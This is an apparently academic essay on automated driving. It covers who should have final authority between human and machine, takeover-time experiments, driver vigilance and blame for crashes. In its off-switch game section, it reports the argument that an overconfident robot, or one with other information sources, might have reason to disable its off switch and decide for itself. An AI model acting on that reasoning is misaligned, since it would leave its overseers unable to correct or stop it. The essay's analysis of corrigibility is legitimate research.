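In *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, Kiener suggests that certain people could take responsibility for a harm simply by declaring that they do. Critics object that a declaration can't create responsibility out of nothing. Kiener's newer reply is that the person who makes the declaration was answerable all along, and that declaring it merely allows others to hold them to account without arbitrariness or injustice. Google did something similar when it accepted some of the responsibility for its test car's collision with a bus. A buyer who accepts a car's terms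 and conditions may also have declared herself responsible, but the company wrote the declaration, and she agreed to it before she could know what she would have to answer for.

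## Whether the human or the machine should have the last word

Someone has to decide in advance whether the human supervisor or the machine controls the car when the two disagree, regardless of who is held responsible for a crash. If the supervisor turns the wheel left while the machine is steering right, the car can carry out only one of the two commands.

### The case for human authority

Designers can't foresee everything that happens on a road. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that a machine could know exactly what a person wants and still choose a disastrous course because it lacked some fact that the person had. Suppose a passenger hears on the radio that a flood has destroyed the next bridge, which is still on the car's map. An override lets her act on what she heard. She has minutes to do so, but she would have only a fraction of a second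 if a child ran out from behind a parked car. This argument therefore mainly supports human authority in situations that leave a person time to react.

People may also value control over the car for its own sake. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel that Germany's transport minister appointed, accepted that there may be a moral duty to introduce automated driving if it prevents enough harm. But it called a legal obligation to use full automation ethically questionable if this meant submitting to "technological imperatives". Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist at the Technical University of Munich, sat on the commission. In the university's *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, he recalls engineers telling the commission that driving becomes less safe when humans intervene. He nevertheless thinks people have a basic right not to submit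 to technology, so they must be able to switch the automation off.

A right to switch off the automation need not include a right to take the wheel in an emergency. A person could switch it off before setting out and drive the whole way. The commission also did not want to rely on humans stepping in at the last second. Under its rules, designers must make abrupt handovers to the driver virtually unnecessary, and the car must be able to reach a safe condition without human help in an emergency.

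### The tunnel problem

In Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014), the philosopher Jason Millar argues for human authority over moral choices. In the article's scenario, an automated car with one occupant approaches a narrow tunnel on a single-lane mountain road. A child runs across the road and trips in front of the entrance. The car can hit and kill the child, or swerve into the wall and kill the occupant.

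Besides the usual question of what the car should do, Millar asks who should decide. He thinks it should usually be the occupant, because the fatal choice is an end-of-life decision for that person. Doctors let patients refuse chemotherapy even if they would choose differently themselves, and forcing the treatment on a patient would be paternalistic. Millar thinks the tunnel problem has no correct answer that designers could apply to every such case, so imposing one would be "paternalism by design". An elderly occupant, for example, might always want to die in the child's place, while someone else might not. Millar would consult occupants only about sufficiently serious choices, since asking about everything would make the cars impractical and delay their safety benefits.

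Roger Crisp replies in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Tunnel Problem* that an override doesn't solve the problem, because there may be no time to use it. Times Higher Education's *Kant is my co-driver* adds that many people want to override the computer when a crash is imminent, which is when humans do worst. Millar can accept both points because under his proposal, as Crisp describes it, buyers would choose an "ethics package" in advance. This would give the human the last word without a pedal or a steering wheel.

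However, the German commission argued that programmers can't anticipate the judgement of a responsible driver in a real dilemma, because so much depends on the particular situation. An owner who chooses a setting when buying the car can't know what that situation will be either.

Crisp also doubts that the problem has no correct answer. Millar would not allow a setting that swerves only to avoid males, and Crisp asks why an occupant's convictions should count within some range but not outside it. He finds it simpler to suppose that there is a correct answer and nobody knows it. Not knowing the answer could still be a reason to let people choose, but Crisp thinks it may favour swerving. Many people think it would be wrong to kill the child, while few think it would be wrong for a driver to sacrifice herself, so swerving minimises the risk of doing wrong. He makes an exception for someone who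 deliberately steps in front of the car to make it swerve.

In a poll in Robohub's *If a death by an autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?*, about 48 percent of respondents found the tunnel problem easy, but they disagreed on the answer. About 47 percent of those who would drive straight on called the question easy, as did about 51 percent of those who would swerve. This disagreement is compatible with both Millar's view and Crisp's.

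More seriously, Millar's medical comparison leaves out the child. A patient who refuses chemotherapy risks only her own life, whereas an occupant who chooses to drive straight on decides that someone else will die. A reader of Crisp's article suggests a better comparison, in which two patients need the same organ and the doctors let one of them decide who gets it. The occupant's autonomy doesn't entitle her to choose the child's death, though it may entitle her to choose her own.

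The alternative is a fixed rule for every car. Lütge says of a similar case on a cliff road that programmers can't decide to sacrifice the driver, so the car should just brake as hard as it can. Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that a car should never swerve if that would endanger other people. He wants places such as pavements to stay safe even when swerving onto one would save more lives. He also doubts that handing control to a human would work in such dilemmas, because people take so long to resume driving.

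### The case for removing the steering wheel

Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, argue that it is unethical to sell driverless cars until they are safer than human drivers. They also argue that human driving should be illegal once the cars pose less risk to third parties than human drivers do.

They start from the idea that people may have a right to risk their own lives, but have a much weaker right to risk other people's. The public tolerates the danger of ordinary driving because it seems necessary for transport, but not the unnecessary danger that drunk driving adds. When a car can drive itself more safely than its owner can, taking the wheel also adds unnecessary danger, so they conclude that human drivers will then be morally equivalent to drunk robots.

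Sparrow and Howard don't think human supervision is a good compromise. If a car is 99.9 percent reliable, an ordinary person will soon stop watching the road, and Sparrow and Howard cite estimates that regaining awareness takes anywhere from 2 seconds to more than 30. Drivers will also lose their skills through lack of practice. The car could monitor its supervisor and slow down if she looked away, but people would see little point in a driverless car they had to watch.

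Sparrow and Howard expect lawsuits to make people stop driving. Someone injured by a human driver could sue the driver for taking the wheel when a safer system was available. The victim could also sue the manufacturer, because a manual mode would count as a design defect once it foreseeably caused casualties. Sparrow and Howard don't expect an immediate ban on all manual driving, since owners keep their cars for about a decade. They think governments are more likely to ban manual modes in new cars, or forbid people to drive cars that can drive themselves.

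One difficulty is deciding which human drivers the machine must outperform. Sparrow and Howard say that a small group of young or reckless drivers causes most road deaths. A machine could therefore be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than most drivers, and a careful driver who gave up the wheel would be taking a greater risk for other people's benefit. Sparrow and Howard argue that engineers will quickly improve machines from being safer than the average driver to being safer than the best one. Even if that doesn't happen, they think governments should give priority to reducing the total number of deaths.

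Others may object to outlawing an ordinary activity at all. *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* reports that philosophers widely treat driving as a clear example of a risk that people may impose on others. Most would reject a theory of risk that implied driving was wrong. Dakota Digital Academy's *A duty to use autonomous vehicles* adds that a duty to use self-driving cars needs far more justification than a permission to use them. Sparrow and Howard can answer that people formed their views about driving when there was no safer way to make the same journey.

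Müller and Gogoll (2020), in *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, also favour banning human drivers from regular traffic once automated cars are significantly safer. But they leave open whether people should still be able to take control in an emergency. Sparrow and Howard's main argument doesn't settle this, because it compares a human driver with a machine driver, whereas an emergency override combines the two. Someone who drives worse than a machine could still catch some of its mistakes.

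### When an override makes a car safer

A simple calculation shows when adding the human helps. Take any moment at which she might intervene, and let

- *e* be the chance that the machine is about to make a harmful error
- *d* be the chance that the human corrects such an error in time
- *f* be the chance that the human wrongly intervenes and causes harm when the machine is not about to err.

Without an override, the chance of harm is *e*. With one, it is *e* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*, which adds the errors she misses to the harm she causes herself. If all harms are equally bad, the override therefore helps only if

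*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Suppose the human catches half of the machine's errors (*d* = 0.5) and intervenes once in every thousand moments when the machine is right (*f* = 0.001). These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The table shows what would happen over 100,000 such moments.

| Chance of a machine error (*e*) | Machine errors | Errors the human corrects | Harms the human causes | Effect of the override |
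|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 500 | 99 | About 400 fewer harms |
| 0.001 | 100 | 50 | About 100 | About 50 more harms |

Giving the same person the same override makes the first car safer but the second more dangerous. The override breaks even when the car's error rate is about 0.002. Below that rate, it causes more harm through needless interventions than it prevents, as Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin worried.

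*d* is fixed in the model, but it probably falls as the machine improves and its supervisor grows less attentive. If *d* fell to 0.05, the override would do harm even at an error rate of 0.01. Experiments on how drivers take back control give a better idea of realistic values of *d*.

The assumption that both errors do equal harm matters just as much. Braking for no reason is usually less dangerous than failing to brake for a pedestrian. If a wrong intervention did only a tenth as much harm as a machine error, the override would help in both rows of the table. A designer might therefore let the supervisor brake at any time but restrict her steering.

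Error rates also vary from place to place. A car that rarely errs on motorways may often err at roadworks, so an override could reduce harm at roadworks but increase it on motorways. The model also leaves out the override's effect on the manufacturer, who may test the car less thoroughly if a human is there to catch its mistakes. And it counts only harms. Someone who values human control for its own sake could accept a few more crashes to keep it, though the people hurt in those crashes might not.

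### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask when a robot designed to do what is best for a person should let that person switch it off. In their off-switch game, the robot is considering an action but is unsure how good it would be for the person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose a car calculates a 90 percent chance that overtaking is worth 1 to its passenger and a 10 percent chance that it is worth −5, while switching off is worth 0. Overtaking at once has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. A passenger who always judged correctly would allow overtaking when it was good for her and switch the car off otherwise, which raises the expected value to 0.9. Deferring to her adds 0.5 because her decision gives the car information it lacked.

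The gain from deferring shrinks as the passenger makes more mistakes. If she chooses wrongly a fifth of the time, deferring is worth 0.62 and the gain is only 0.22. At two-fifths, deferring is worth 0.34, and the car does better by overtaking at once. The gain also shrinks as the car becomes more confident. If it were 99 percent sure that overtaking was good, it should not defer to a passenger who erred more than about one time in 20, and if it were completely certain, it would have reason to defer only to a passenger who never erred.

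Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a more general result for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve. The gain from deferring is

σ² × *r* − |μ| × *c*.

Here σ² is the variance of the robot's beliefs, which measures its uncertainty, and *r* measures how strongly the human's permission depends on the action's real value. The term |μ| is the size of the robot's best estimate of that value, and *c* is the chance that the human overrules the choice the robot would have made. The robot therefore does better to defer when it is unsure and the human is a good judge. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and the human's rationality.

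Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the opposite extreme with a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It is clear what the car should do, and a toddler could hardly tell whether the car was doing it, so showing the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible.

The inequality depends on how often the machine actually errs, whereas a robot in the off-switch game relies on its own estimate. An overconfident car would have too little reason to accept correction, even if it erred often. Deliberately making the car less confident is a poor solution because it would make the car less useful.

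The robot in the game also loses nothing by waiting, but a car at motorway speed can't pause while its passenger thinks. The human's decision is the game robot's only source of information about what is good for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that if a robot had other sources, it might have reason to disable the switch, find out what it needed to know, and then decide for itself.

### Cars that override their drivers

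A car can also correct its driver, as Toyota's Guardian does. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, use probability theory to challenge the common principle that humans must always have final authority over automation. They consider a driver who doesn't react when the vehicle ahead brakes sharply, and one who begins to change lanes without noticing a faster vehicle coming up behind.

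In either case, the computer can warn the driver or intervene itself. A warning prevents a crash only if the computer detects both the danger and the driver's mistake, and the driver then responds in time. An intervention doesn't need the driver to respond. Suppose, for illustration, that the computer detects each of these correctly 95 percent of the time and that drivers respond in time to 70 percent of warnings. Warnings would then prevent about 63 percent of the crashes, and interventions about 90 percent. But mistaken interventions do more harm than mistaken warnings, because emergency braking on a clear road may cause a rear-end collision, while a false alarm is only annoying.

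Inagaki and Sheridan distinguish two kinds of intervention for the lane change. Under hard protection, the car temporarily ignores the driver's steering. Under soft protection, the steering wheel stiffens, but the driver can still change lanes by pushing harder. Hard protection prevents more crashes, but it also blocks the driver completely when the computer is wrong. Soft protection leaves the last word with the human, but it does not stop a mistaken driver who pushes hard enough.

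Inagaki and Sheridan describe earlier simulator experiments in which drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection, even though the computer never made a mistake. They suggest that people will let a machine do something they have failed to do, but are reluctant to let it stop them from doing what they want.

Maurer, Erbach and colleagues, in *Designing a Guardian Angel*, found a similar difference. They had 24 people each drive two routes in a simulator. On one, a police car sped across a junction just as the participant pulled away from the stop line, and the participant's car braked and steered slightly left to avoid it. On the other, the experimenters had participants take a photograph and write a text message so that they would miss a sign. The car then braked hard and made the turn for them. Half the participants heard beeps during these overrides,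 and the other half heard a spoken explanation.

After the first route, 23 of the 24 said they would like the safety system in their own car. Opinions on the second system were mixed. During the safety override, most participants kept pressing the accelerator. When the car made the turn for them, people tried to resist it with the steering wheel and pedals. Avoiding a collision is a better reason to intervene than avoiding a detour, but participants were also busy with their phones on the second route, which may have made that override more startling.

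The spoken explanation was more popular than the beeps, but it did not persuade everyone. One participant, who thought he had the junction under control, told the car that it was lying. Another asked whether he could drive again, which shows that a machine override also needs a clear way to return control. All but one participant wanted advance warning, though an emergency system may not have time to give it.

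In a later questionnaire, which covered trust in more abstract terms, only 8 participants were willing to hand control to the car in critical situations. Another 10 were undecided or said it depended on the situation, and 6 wanted to drive without automation. Some participants who wanted the safety system must therefore not have accepted the general principle behind it.

The participants' enthusiasm for the safety system may also be fragile. They came from Bosch, which housed the simulator, and a nearby university, and almost all said they had a high affinity for technology. The simulated car never overrode them by mistake, so they experienced the benefits of its interventions without the harm that *f* represents. When asked what they would do if such a system behaved erratically, 14 said they would stop using it and 2 said they would keep using it.

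## How well drivers take back control

Whether an override makes a car safer depends heavily on *d*, the chance that the human corrects the machine's error in time. Psychologists and engineers have run well over a hundred experiments that bear on *d*, most of them in driving simulators. In the usual design, the car drives itself for a while and then signals the human to take over. Fewer experiments study human supervisors when the car makes a mistake without a signal, although lawyers and philosophers who write about these cars are at least as concerned with that case.

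### A standard takeover experiment

In *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues describe an experiment that many later ones resemble. Each of 32 BMW employees sat in a full-size car on a moving platform, with a motorway projected around it. The simulated car drove itself at up to 120 km/h. The experimenters told participants that the system was flawless and that they need not watch the road unless it signalled them to take over. Participants spent much of the drive on a visually demanding task, half of them using a handheld tablet.

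After about 14 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved into the middle lane, revealing an accident that blocked the lane ahead. At the same moment, a tone sounded and an icon lit up on the dashboard. Half the participants had 5 seconds before they would hit the crashed vehicles, and the other half had 7. They could brake to a stop or move into the middle lane, which was empty, but they had to check to know that. A separate group drove the same route manually, with no warning tone.

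Takeover time is how long a driver takes to begin steering or braking after the request to take over. To exclude accidental movements, Gold and colleagues counted steering only once the wheel had turned 2 degrees, and braking only once the pedal was a tenth of the way down. Participants with 5 seconds' warning began to brake after 2.06 seconds on average and to steer after 2.27 seconds. Those with 7 seconds' warning took 3.10 and 3.65 seconds, more than a second longer in each case.

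The experiment also measured how well people drove once they had taken over. In both groups, only a minority of those who changed lanes looked over their shoulder first. The experimenters had not put a car in the blind spot, so nobody could hit one. With 5 seconds' warning, the drivers' peak acceleration, which shows how hard they braked or swerved, was more than twice that of the manual drivers, and with 7 seconds it was about three times as high. Three people in the 5-second group stopped when they didn't need to or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

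These were small groups. After exclusions, the analysis covered 28 people who took over from the automation and 13 who drove manually.

### What lengthens takeover time

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments on takeover time, with 4,556 participants in total. The mean of the 520 average takeover times, one for each group and set of conditions, was 2.72 seconds. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Participants near the fast end of this range had to brake when a bright red stop sign appeared, while those at the slow end had a 60-second countdown.

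Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same experiment to find out what causes the differences. The table gives the average effect of each change.

| Change | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer warning instead of a shorter one | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a device, such as a tablet | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed before the request, instead of staying alert | 1.19 seconds slower |
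| Other traffic around the car | 0.49 seconds slower |
| A visual task that leaves the hands free | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Being able to anticipate the request | 0.54 seconds faster |
| A request, instead of only the danger itself | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second faster |
| A sound or vibration, instead of only a visual signal | 1.41 seconds faster |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and the type of signal each come from five or fewer experiments. Age had no clear effect, even in experiments that compared people aged about 20 with people aged about 70.

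The effect of a longer warning makes it hard to use these numbers to decide what a driver was able to do. Zhang and colleagues explain the effect by distinguishing the ability to react quickly from the motivation to do so. Drivers with time to spare sit up, check their mirrors and work out what is going on. Someone who took 6 seconds might have taken 3 if a lorry had been in front of her. An average takeover time therefore measures what people did in a particular situation, while the ability condition concerns what they could have done. What drivers do is probably closest to what they can do in emergencies.

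In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied takeovers without an emergency. Their 26 participants rode in a simulated car on a motorway, either monitoring the system or reading a newspaper, and took over when the system prompted them. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), they needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control. The newspaper readers were slower on average, and their times varied more.

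The spread in takeover times matters more than the average, because the slowest drivers are the most likely to crash. Zhang and colleagues found that the average and the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) rise together, with a correlation of 0.82. Conditions that slow the typical driver by a second therefore tend to slow some drivers by much more. In some of the experiments, there were also drivers who never responded, and the published averages leave them out.

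Researchers have not agreed on how much warning a car should give before the driver takes back control. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and found recommendations ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. Seven seconds is a common choice for distracted drivers, but some of the research they reviewed suggests that this is too short for most people in real conditions. Drivers may also mistake a very long warning for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer for the manoeuvre. In the experiments they compared, drivers took over in 2.65 seconds on average, and the recommended warnings left about 6 more seconds for what happens afterwards.

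### Driving after the takeover

Drivers can have their hands on the wheel well before they understand the scene. Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025), in *Highly automated driving*, describe an earlier experiment in which a harder secondary task did not affect how quickly people put their hands back on the wheel, but made their driving afterwards significantly worse. In another experiment, practical training made people take over faster but did not improve where they looked.

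*Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* separates the two stages in 540 takeovers. Drivers took 3.12 seconds on average to press a button to take over, and nobody needed more than 5.55. They then took another 3.89 seconds on average to regain control, and one driver took 21.2. The standard deviation was 0.62 seconds for the first stage and 2.81 for the second, so most of the difference between good and bad takeovers arose after many experiments would have stopped timing. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) mentions a study in which some drivers pressed the brake and could then do nothing else to avoid a collision.

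Schnebelen and colleagues tested 118 drivers in a scenario that required more than pressing the brake or turning the wheel. Participants read a text on a side screen until 2 seconds before the car asked them to take over. The request came 8 seconds before the car would reach a stationary vehicle. Two faster cars were approaching from behind in the left-hand lane, and the first was in the blind spot 3 seconds after the request. Participants could move between the two cars, wait for both to pass, or brake hard enough to stop. The scenario came from an earlier study, in which 59 percent of participants hit something.

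That result is much worse than takeover times alone would suggest, since most people begin to steer or brake well within 8 seconds. Many of these drivers presumably acted in time but did the wrong thing.

The researchers also gave participants a series of cognitive tests. The best predictors of avoiding a collision were memory for spatial positions, skill at following a moving target by hand, and the distance a person drove each year. A model using such measures predicted the outcome correctly about 71 percent of the time. People who were better at suppressing impulses and distractions did worse, possibly because they concentrated too hard on the reading. If these results hold up, two equally conscientious supervisors may differ a good deal in how well they can respond to the same warning, and neither is likely to know which of them would respond better.

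### How many drivers would be too late

We can now compare the half second and ten seconds that the two supervisors had to brake with real takeover times. The time budget here is the time between a takeover request and the moment at which a crash can no longer be avoided. Most researchers use the term for the whole time until impact, but a driver can't use all of that. A car travelling at 120 km/h and braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, needs about 69 metres to stop. Without braking, it would cover that distance in about 2 seconds. The 5- and 7-second warnings that Gold and colleagues gave therefore left drivers who chose to brake with time budgets of about 3 and 5 seconds.

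Three sets of takeover times show the range:

- People who had to brake for a red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.24, in an experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite.
- Participants in the 7-second group of Gold and colleagues began to brake after 3.10 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.66.
- Participants in the same group began to steer after 3.65 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.33.

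Liang and colleagues report that takeover times usually have a long tail of slow drivers. Fitting a log-normal curve, which has this shape, to each average and standard deviation gives a rough estimate of the share of drivers who would take over too late.

| Time budget | Braking for a stop sign | Braking after a distracting task | Steering after a distracting task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 97% | 100% | 100% |
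| 3 seconds | Almost none | 52% | 65% |
| 5 seconds | Almost none | 1% | 14% |
| 10 seconds | Almost none | Almost none | 0.1% |

Practically everyone reacts too late when given half a second, even people who are waiting for a signal to brake. Real cars sometimes give drivers only about this much warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) describes road tests in which two cars reached situations they could not handle and began to leave their lanes. One issued its takeover request 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. A driver who relied on either request would have had almost no chance of using the car's manual mode.

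With ten seconds, nearly everyone who responds at all begins in time. The spread matters a great deal at intermediate times. At 5 seconds, the two distracted columns differ by a factor of about 14, although their averages are only half a second apart.

The 3-second row is too pessimistic because it assumes that people react no faster when they have less time. Participants given the shorter warning began to brake after 2.06 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.34. On the same assumptions, only about 1 percent of them would need more than 3 seconds. The 10-second row is too optimistic because it leaves out people who never respond. If one driver in 50 has fallen asleep, at least 2 percent will not respond in time, however long the time budget is.

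The table also counts a driver as in time if she only begins to act, so it gives roughly an upper limit on *d*. The scenario with the two faster cars suggests that the true figure can be much lower.

### Failures without a request

When a car fails to detect a pedestrian, its supervisor hears no warning tone. She must first realise that something is wrong, and the time she has to respond starts when the danger becomes visible, even if she is looking away.

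In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks that were too hard to automate. The operator also loses practice at the routine work, because the machine does it. And the operator's main job becomes watching for rare failures, which people are bad at. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) write in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* that the better a car's automation, the less attention drivers pay and the less capable they are of taking over. *Meaningful Human Control over Automated Driving Systems* (2018) adds that supervising a car requires different skills from handling one, so drivers may lack the skills to supervise.

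There is some direct evidence that vigilance declines. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Greenlee and colleagues in which people pressed a button whenever they saw a hazard during a 40-minute drive. Overall, supervisors of an automated car did about as well as manual drivers, but their performance fell more steeply as the drive went on. They raised more false alarms and became worse at telling hazardous events from harmless ones. In terms of the earlier calculation, *d* was probably falling while *f*, the chance of a needless and harmful intervention, was rising. However, pressing a button is easier than swerving, and a mistaken press does no damage.

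Lee and colleagues measured real driving responses by having 48 participants each drive through a simulated town four times, by day and after dark. Participants drove manually twice and used a hands-free automated system twice. Pedestrians walked towards the road and sometimes stepped into it, and oncoming cars sometimes turned across the participant's path. The experimenters told participants that the system could not detect any of these hazards.

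When driving manually, most people responded before a potential hazard became an actual one, but when supervising, they tended to respond afterwards. Overconfidence in the car does not obviously explain this delay, because participants knew that the car would do nothing. Lee and colleagues suggest that people who steer continuously keep their eyes and hands coordinated, and that they lose this coordination when the machine steers. If so, a supervisor may be slower than a driver even if she is attentive and does not overestimate the system.

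Some supervisors catch these failures. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (2024) quotes people who used the test version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving. One said that the drive home was fine until the car almost drove into a building, and that they then grabbed the wheel and braked. Another avoided an object in the road only because a passenger pointed it out. Such interviews show that drivers sometimes take over without being asked by the car, and that this can prevent crashes. But people who have crashed are harder to recruit, so the interviews are weak evidence of how often supervisors fail.

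A supervisor may also be wrong about who is driving. In *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience* (2023), an experimenter in a Tesla Model X asked the driver to turn Autopilot back on, but the driver had thought it was already on. The human in this situation has become the primary driver without realising it, which is a different mistake from missing an intervention.

### Watching the road without acting

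Victor and colleagues ran the most troubling of these experiments, on a test track in Sweden. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) reanalyses the results for 76 of the drivers in detail.

Each participant sat in a Volvo that appeared to drive itself, although a safety driver was in the back seat to control it. The experimenters explained that the system had limits, gave objects in the lane as an example, and told participants to steer or brake whenever necessary. For 30 minutes the car followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h without trouble.

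The participant's car then came over a crest, and a stationary object was visible in the lane ahead, a garbage bag for some participants and an inflatable car for others. They could see it from about 11 seconds away until the vehicle in front hid it at about 8 seconds. At about 3 seconds, that vehicle swerved out of the lane and the object reappeared. The participant's car neither braked nor gave a warning.

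Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28 percent) hit the object. They were looking at the road, and all but one of the 76 kept their eyes on it throughout the last 2 seconds. A third of those who crashed never touched the steering wheel during the event, about half never began to steer, and none braked.

Nearly all of the drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to deal with the object, even though they had learned half an hour earlier that it might not. All 21 drivers who crashed reported high trust in the automation, but so did 25 who avoided the object. High-trust drivers began to steer later, at a median of 1.10 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.91 seconds for low-trust drivers. Participants rated their trust after the event, so the outcome may have influenced their ratings, and Pipkorn and colleagues treat the link between trust and crashing only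 as an association.

These drivers resemble the one in the earlier example who sees a lorry and waits for her car to brake. They had seen the danger but did not realise until too late, if at all, that they needed to respond. Half an hour of faultless driving had encouraged them to believe that the car would act, so they had less than the full 3 seconds to choose a response. Beckers and colleagues include choosing a response in their definition of ability. A simpler reading of the ability condition would count these drivers as able to prevent the crash, because they had a working override and most people in the same position avoided it.

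The earlier-fault argument applies more strongly to some of the drivers who crashed than to others. Pipkorn and colleagues report a separate analysis in which 70 percent of those who crashed had looked at the road relatively little during the preceding half hour. The other 30 percent had not shown this pattern, so looking away can't be the whole explanation.

In the experiment, 55 of the 76 drivers corrected the machine's error in time, which gives a rough value for *d* of 0.72. That value is for one large, visible obstacle after 30 minutes of supervision, which is short compared with months of commuting. The experiment did not vary the car's reliability, so it can't confirm that *d* falls as the machine improves, although the results for trust are what one would expect if it did.

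### What reminders and alerts change

Driver monitoring systems, the usual remedy for the problem Bainbridge described, track a supervisor's eyes or hands and remind her when she stops paying attention. On the Swedish track, drivers who looked away too long or too often received a message telling them to watch the road, followed by more insistent ones if they ignored it. Victor and colleagues found that the reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel.

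More than a quarter of the drivers crashed despite the reminders. Since every driver was subject to them, the experiment can't show how many more would have crashed without them. It does show that a system can classify a driver as attentive when she has no intention of acting. Monitoring is better suited to cases such as the Uber crash in Arizona, where the safety driver had been watching television on her phone, according to *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring*.

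The evidence is mixed on whether keeping hands on the wheel helps drivers take back control. On the Swedish track, 9 of the 30 drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who did not have to. The two groups began to steer at about the same time. But Pipkorn and colleagues mention another study, in which the car drifted out of its lane without warning. Requiring drivers who had ignored reminders to keep their hands on the wheel led to more successful interventions. Lee and colleagues cite a third study, in which people reacted faster to failures that came without warning when their hands were on the wheel.

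The type of failure may explain the difference. If the car steers wrongly, a driver with her hands on the wheel can feel it move and may resist by reflex. If the car drives straight towards an obstacle, she feels nothing unusual because the wheel doesn't move.

Alerts about a specific danger seem more useful than reminders to pay attention, when the car can give them. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over about 0.6 seconds sooner when the car asked them to than when they had to notice the event themselves, and about 1.4 seconds sooner when the request was a sound or vibration rather than a light or icon. Pipkorn and colleagues expect that a warning would also have made the drivers on the Swedish track act earlier, but they did not test this. Alerts help least with the failures that most need a human, because a car can't warn anyone about an obstacle it hasn't detected.

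### From the simulator to the road

Nearly all of the 129 experiments that Zhang and colleagues combined took place in simulators, and only 5 used a real car. There are reasons to expect simulators both to overstate and to understate how well drivers take back control on real roads.

Drivers may take back control faster in simulators than they would on real roads. Participants know that something will happen within the hour, and in many experiments it happens several times. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) acknowledges that some participants could roughly predict the next takeover request, and suggests that reaction times may be longer on real roads, where requests are rare. Zhang and colleagues found that people took back control a full second faster the second time, and 92 of their 129 experiments tested the same people under more than one condition.

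Drivers can't get hurt in a simulator, and Zhang and colleagues point out that people who feel little danger have less reason to hurry. They conclude that the direction of an effect may carry over to the road even if the number of seconds does not. For example, a handheld phone probably delays drivers in taking back control on the road too, but perhaps not by 1.33 seconds.

Experimenters also tend to give participants a single task, whereas people left alone in a car may switch between messages, videos and food. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks*, tested 32 people in a simulator and found that the variety of tasks and frequent switching between them both significantly influenced how participants took back control.

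Takeover times in real vehicles also vary. Liang and colleagues report 1,143 takeovers in vehicles from four manufacturers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The overall average was 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the combined experiments. But the drivers, vehicles and reasons for taking over all differed, so the comparison doesn't show that ordinary owners are faster on the road.

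*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) presents the largest recent collection of road data, with 16,446 recordings of takeovers by 364 drivers. Each recording covers the 10 seconds before and after the driver assistance switched off. About two-thirds of the takeovers involved the manufacturer's own system, and the rest involved openpilot, a driver-assistance program that also made the recordings. Wang and Zhou excluded takeovers in which the driver simply wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, which left 6,206.

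In about two-thirds of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the system switched off. This is expected when drivers supervising the system intervene without a request, and it makes the switch-off time a poor measure of when they noticed a problem.

Danger often continued after the driver took over. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5 percent of these, it came closer to a collision in the next 5 seconds than in the previous 5, measured by how soon the two would have collided at their current speeds. When the driver braked, this time to collision was shortest, on average, about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. Some of this delay is the time braking takes to have an effect, but it still counts against the time budget. A supervisor who reaches the pedal with a second to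 spare may therefore have less margin than she thinks.

Many of the recordings came from volunteers who had fitted openpilot to their own cars and who may understand driver assistance better than the average owner. A more serious limitation is that every recording contains a takeover, so the collection omits supervisors who should have intervened but never did. It therefore can't supply a value of *d* for ordinary roads.

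## Whom people blame when a human could have intervened

People who hear about a fatal crash form opinions about who was to blame, usually without knowing how long the supervisor had to react or how hard it is to watch a machine for an hour. Psychologists study these opinions with vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary crashes. When a human and a machine share control of a car and both make a mistake, participants in most of these experiments blame the human more. The size of the difference varies widely, and some experiments have found no difference or more blame for the machine.

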